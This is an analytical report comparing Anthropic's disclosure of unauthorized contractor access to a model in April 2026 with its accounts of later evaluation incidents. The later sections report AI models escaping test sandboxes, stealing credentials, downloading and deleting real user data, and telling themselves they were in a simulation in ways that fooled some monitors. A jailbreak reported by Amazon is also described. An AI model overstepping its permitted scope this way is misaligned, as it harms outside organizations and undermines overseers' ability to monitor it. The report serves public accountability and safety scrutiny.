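If the category did apply, Anthropic would have owed the AI Office a first report by April 26, counting from April 21, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Neither report would have been public.

The April access better fits what the code calls a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories don't have to report a near miss by itself, but they include data on near misses when they report patterns behind a serious incident.

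The Commission also had little power to compel Anthropic's cooperation in April, because the AI Office could not enforce the rules until August 2. On April 17 the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. He added that the code still obliged the company to assess risks from a service that "may or may not" be offered in Europe.

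PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission was contacting Anthropic and had "received certain information". He was speaking during broader talks about the model's cyber risks and did not specify whether the information covered the unauthorized use. No EU body was a Glasswing partner at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first.

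### Contracts

A contract may have required Anthropic to give notice where the law did not. Its contracts with Glasswing partners and vendors do not appear to be public, nor does any agreement with the NSA. Business contracts commonly require a company to notify a customer when an incident exposes that customer's data. Anthropic later found that nobody had reached customer data, which suggests that such a clause would not have applied.

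A partner would have needed a broader clause that covered unauthorized use of the model itself. Large banks and government agencies have the bargaining power to ask for one. If any did, Anthropic may have sent them notices that they had agreed to keep confidential.

### Scrutiny in Congress

Members of Congress were questioning Anthropic's security before Mythos Preview launched. On April 2, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Amodei about that week's leak of Claude Code's source code. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* reports that he supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon but feared a rival could copy Claude, which he called "a critical part of our national security operations" in the letter.

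Gottheimer also asked why Anthropic had weakened some internal safety rules and how vulnerable Claude was to further attacks by outsiders. He worried that attackers would use the coming Mythos model. The Discord group said its members were using Mythos Preview five days later. That access would have been relevant to any answer Anthropic sent after learning of it, but no answer appears to be public.

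#### The May 13 briefing

Three weeks after Bloomberg's story, Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed briefing on Mythos. Logan Graham and Josh Tilstra led the briefing, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*, citing The Hill. Graham is on Anthropic's frontier red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and Tilstra is on its national security policy team.

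The published accounts do not list the members who attended, but they name some who did not, including the committee's top Democrat, Bennie Thompson, and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee, the Republican Andy Ogles and the Democrat Delia Ramirez. The members best placed to follow up on a security failure were therefore absent. Ramirez's staff were to pass on a summary.

Anthropic demonstrated live how Mythos finds and reasons about software vulnerabilities. A committee aide told Government Executive that it was one of the first such demonstrations for Congress (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*). Members asked which agencies were using the model, where CISA stood, and whether the Pentagon's supply-chain designation was an obstacle. They also discussed competition with China, safeguards for advanced models, and the risks to state governments and water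 systems.

Neither article mentions the unauthorized access in April. It may still have come up, since a question about safeguards could easily have led to it and both articles rely on unnamed people who described only part of a private meeting. But the aide's main conclusion was that civilian agencies needed access to the most advanced models, which suggests the committee was more worried about federal agencies going without those models than about the unauthorized access.

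Ogles planned a hearing on Mythos, and committee Democrats asked for a classified briefing. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, had received a separate briefing from General Joshua Rudd, who runs the NSA. Warner gave Politico no details, so it is unknown whether Rudd discussed the April access.

### The June 12 order

A month later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the version with extra safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public that week. The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone outside the United States or to a foreigner inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign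 access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

#### The South Korean telecom company

The administration had been uneasy for some weeks about access to Mythos. Anthropic had given it a list of 111 organizations with early access, according to a Washington Post report cited in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic then added 50 more, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Officials objected to a South Korean telecom company they suspected of ties to China.

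Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* places it among the roughly 150 organizations that joined Glasswing in early June. SK Telecom denied any connection to China. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* notes that SK Telecom's parent group has large business interests in China and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009, which is weak evidence of a security risk in 2026.

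The White House told Anthropic to cut SK Telecom off, and Anthropic did so at once. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls at the time but did not impose them. The episode still reduced the administration's confidence in Anthropic's handling of sensitive technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

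This dispute and the April access were both about who could reach Mythos. But Anthropic had chosen to admit SK Telecom, whereas the contractors were using a model nobody had assigned to them. A government review of the partner list could identify a questionable partner, but it would not have identified the contractors unless the list also included Anthropic's suppliers, and no account of the list mentions suppliers.

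#### The jailbreak and the dispute over it

The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon to the government that its researchers had found a possible jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of getting the model to ignore its safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official also said the models had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their own defences.

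In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and objected that it gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the jailbreak technique to be essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

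A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the new release and said the company's dealings with the government had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

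#### The lawmakers' questions

On June 18, Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, and Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Liccardo's office, they asked for the legal authority behind the order, the technical tests that supported it, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities. They also asked when officials had first raised concerns with Anthropic and whether the company had been given a chance to fix the problem. They requested answers by June 26.

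The lawmakers did not ask about the April access by name, though a full answer to their question about earlier concerns might have shown whether the access had influenced officials. They asked about the government's conduct and assumed throughout that it was valuable to have the models available.

#### How it ended

The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for trusted cyber-defence partners. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The general shutdown had lasted 19 days. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

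By late June, more of the government was using Mythos than in April. The Next Web (2026) reported on June 24 that the NSA had permission to keep running it on classified networks and that CISA had been testing it.

None of these accounts links the order to the April access. The officials who explained it to reporters cited the jailbreak, SK Telecom and Anthropic's behaviour in June, and the company's statement does not mention the contractors. The order also covered different models from the one the Discord group used. Officials who remembered April may have lost confidence sooner in June, but that is speculation.

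In return for the end of the export controls, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to search for security risks and fix them, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The reporting commitment goes further than SB 53 because malicious activity can be reportable before anyone is hurt. Whether it would cover another case like April's depends on how Anthropic and the government define "malicious", since the contractors broke the rules but say they only built websites.

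## Comparison with the July 2026 test incidents

In April, people used an Anthropic model without permission, whereas in the July test incidents, Anthropic's models entered outside organizations' computer systems during security tests that Anthropic had set up with Irregular, an outside evaluator. Both failures happened in work that Anthropic shared with another company, and something outside Anthropic prompted both discoveries. Anthropic published far more about the test incidents, which gives a good idea of what it could have disclosed about April.

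### From the first search to the first account

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records for similar cases, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It searched 141,006 evaluation runs (single attempts by a model at a test) in which Claude could have reached the internet.

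Anthropic found worrying transcripts on the first day of its search and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which involved six runs and three models. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30, a week after the search began.

Anthropic said the cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test machines connected to the internet without either company knowing. Its test prompts had told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic also listed precautions that both companies had neglected, such as checking every connection before a test and watching the logs while it ran. It said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

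In the incident that Anthropic considered most serious, a model took credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published, so its claim to have notified all three on July 27 was somewhat overstated.

A month later, Anthropic admitted that the security work it had begun in April had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had already made a similar admission about the contractors' platforms. In both cases, Anthropic had apparently paid too little attention to systems it shared with outside firms.

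### The fourth incident

Anthropic's second account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on September 9. It revealed that the July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the records so that it could publish quickly. In August, while gathering material for an outside review, staff found the missed transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

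Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all of its Frontier Red Team's transcripts, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and records from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

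The scan found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. If a scan had a 70% chance of catching each incident, it would still catch all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The scan's designers also knew what the four incidents looked like. In separate tests, some of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed one of the incidents because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. The scan is therefore good evidence that there weren't dozens of other serious incidents, but much weaker evidence that there weren't one or two.

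Stan dates the discovery of the fourth incident to August. If that is right, Anthropic already knew about the incident when it described its security changes on August 31. It mentioned only the three incidents it had already published and a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute. In July, Anthropic had taken six days to go from discovery to publication.

#### A changed explanation

Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was mainly at fault, not the models' behaviour. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted those statements.

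After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The open connection still explained how the models reached real systems, but it no longer fully explained what they did there.

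The September account also describes more harm in the incident with the production database, where the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The deletion is missing from the July account, possibly because Anthropic did not yet know about it. Readers of that account therefore could not have known that the company had lost records, which is a different problem from having a stranger read them.

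### METR's investigation

On July 30 Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The two had signed an agreement by September 9. It gave METR access to employees, who could share confidential information, and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. The initial term was eight weeks and could be extended. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

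METR does not appear to have published its findings. Its *Updates* page listed no report on the incidents as of November 23, but that isn't conclusive, because the page omits at least one other METR report on Anthropic. Eight weeks from September 9 would have ended on November 4, though an extension could explain the delay.

METR's other assessments of Anthropic that autumn were separate from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied solely on the company's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

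Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The first results suggest that deep access does not guarantee a full public account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

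A report on the test incidents might need fewer redactions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster, and an explanation of why a test machine was online would contain little such information.

Anthropic also examined the UK case, as it had promised, in which the AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on October 23 alongside a report by the institute. In nine of 43 runs, the model had gone beyond the scope of the test and taken actions that affected real people and organizations.

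### Congressman Casar's questions

The July account was detailed, but some members of Congress wanted much more. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reports that 22 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Dario Amodei on August 10. A similar letter to OpenAI had 29 signatories. The lawmakers called for hearings on the incidents at both companies.

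Anthropic replied on August 24. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and said that Anthropic had failed to release the logs or fully answer most of the questions. Casar still wanted to know, among other things, which period the 141,006 runs covered and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later.

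Casar also asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity, such as unexpected network traffic, before July 23. The question was reasonable because OpenAI had acknowledged that one of its teams saw its models communicating without authorization in late May but did not escalate the matter. Anthropic said in its July account that neither company knew about the open connection, but this does not rule out that someone saw a sign of it without recognizing what it meant.

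Casar objected that, without the logs, no outsider could check Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents. The September assessment partly addressed this objection, but it relied on Anthropic's own tests. The company reported that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, while the filters in a separate product mode would have blocked two.

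Anthropic released a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident with the September assessment. On July 30 it had promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript within a week. If the September release was the first, it was about five weeks late.

Neither of Casar's letters mentions the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview. Both mention April 2026, but only as the date of the earliest test incident known at the time. The lawmakers had little information about the contractors on August 10, because Anthropic's fuller account of them did not appear until August 14. Casar could have asked about it by September.

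In one of the unanswered questions, Casar asked about Anthropic's internal rules for escalating an incident to its leadership and reporting it to affected parties and the government. If those rules also covered unauthorized use of a model, seeing them would help outsiders judge whether Anthropic followed its own procedures in April.

### The two responses side by side

The April column is based on the assumption that the contractors described in Anthropic's August Risk Report either were the Discord group or gave its members access. This is very probable but unconfirmed.

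| | April access | Test incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A flaw let contractors obtain an API key; Anthropic disclosed this in August | A misunderstanding with Irregular left test machines online; Anthropic later also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Scope | A few contractors used Mythos Preview for about two weeks, as well as other models; their requests are not public | Four incidents in seven runs, the earliest in January; Anthropic described the effects but did not name the affected organizations |
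| Method of investigation | Not public | A search of 141,006 runs, then a two-stage scan of about 481 million transcripts |
| People notified | No public notice; a California bulletin contains assurances from Anthropic of unknown origin | Irregular and the affected organizations; Anthropic reached one of them only after publishing |
| Repairs | Anthropic closed the route the same day; it has published no new rules for data-labelling vendors | New monitoring, stronger isolation and published practices for outside testers |
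| Outside review | None announced | METR has an agreement to investigate; no findings as of November 23 |
| Later corrections | None to the April statement, though the August account gave more detail | A fourth incident and a revised explanation of the models' behaviour |

Outsiders could recognize the two corrections to Anthropic's July account, shown in the last row, only because the first version had made definite claims. In April the company said so little that later findings could hardly contradict it, so the corrections don't necessarily mean that the July response was worse.

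### Why Anthropic said more in July

Anthropic broke the news of the test incidents itself, in a blog post that Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) credits. It therefore had a week to investigate before the press asked questions. In April it had to respond to Bloomberg's reporting, possibly within hours of learning about the access. The short notice is a good explanation for a brief first statement, but it can't explain why a fuller account took nearly four months.

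OpenAI's disclosure also made it easier for Anthropic to speak, because another leading company had already admitted a similar failure and Anthropic could present its own as less alarming. Anthropic had no such comparison to make in April, but its July account ends with a list of differences between the two cases, most of them favourable to Anthropic.

The presence of outside victims probably mattered more. The test incidents had exposed other organizations' data and credentials, and Anthropic had to warn those organizations so that they could repair the damage. Any of them could then have told a journalist. The April access had no known victims outside Anthropic, which didn't make it unimportant but did make it easier for the company to keep the details private.

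Fear of legal action is a less convincing explanation, because the legal risk from the test incidents was probably greater. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* noted that the incidents raised questions about liability. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that an advocacy group sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face incident. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

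Anthropic published its July account despite that kind of risk. It might have had a different legal reason for caution in April, such as a possible claim against the contractors or their employers, or a request from investigators to stay silent. There is no public evidence of either.

The vendors' involvement would also explain some of the secrecy. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the review, began its own investigation and appeared by name in the published account. The data-labelling vendors may have refused to be named, or their contracts may have prevented it. But Anthropic described the test incidents without naming the organizations its models had entered, and it could have protected the vendors by leaving them unnamed too.

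METR's experience is a closer parallel to April in some respects. On August 31, METR published an account of two security incidents, in one of which attackers had stolen an API key. It explained what had happened and how it had responded, even though it believed that no sensitive information had been exposed. The stolen key gave access only to public models, so METR had less to be embarrassed about than Anthropic did. The incidents had happened earlier in the year, so METR also waited some time before publishing its account.

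Anthropic may also have been more willing to discuss the test incidents because they involved model misbehaviour. The company employs researchers to study why models misbehave, and these cases gave them something to learn from and publish. A contractor with the wrong API key is a more ordinary security problem. In September, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour and alignment, with clear criteria for what to report and when. As described, that process would not cover another case like April's unless the model had also misbehaved.
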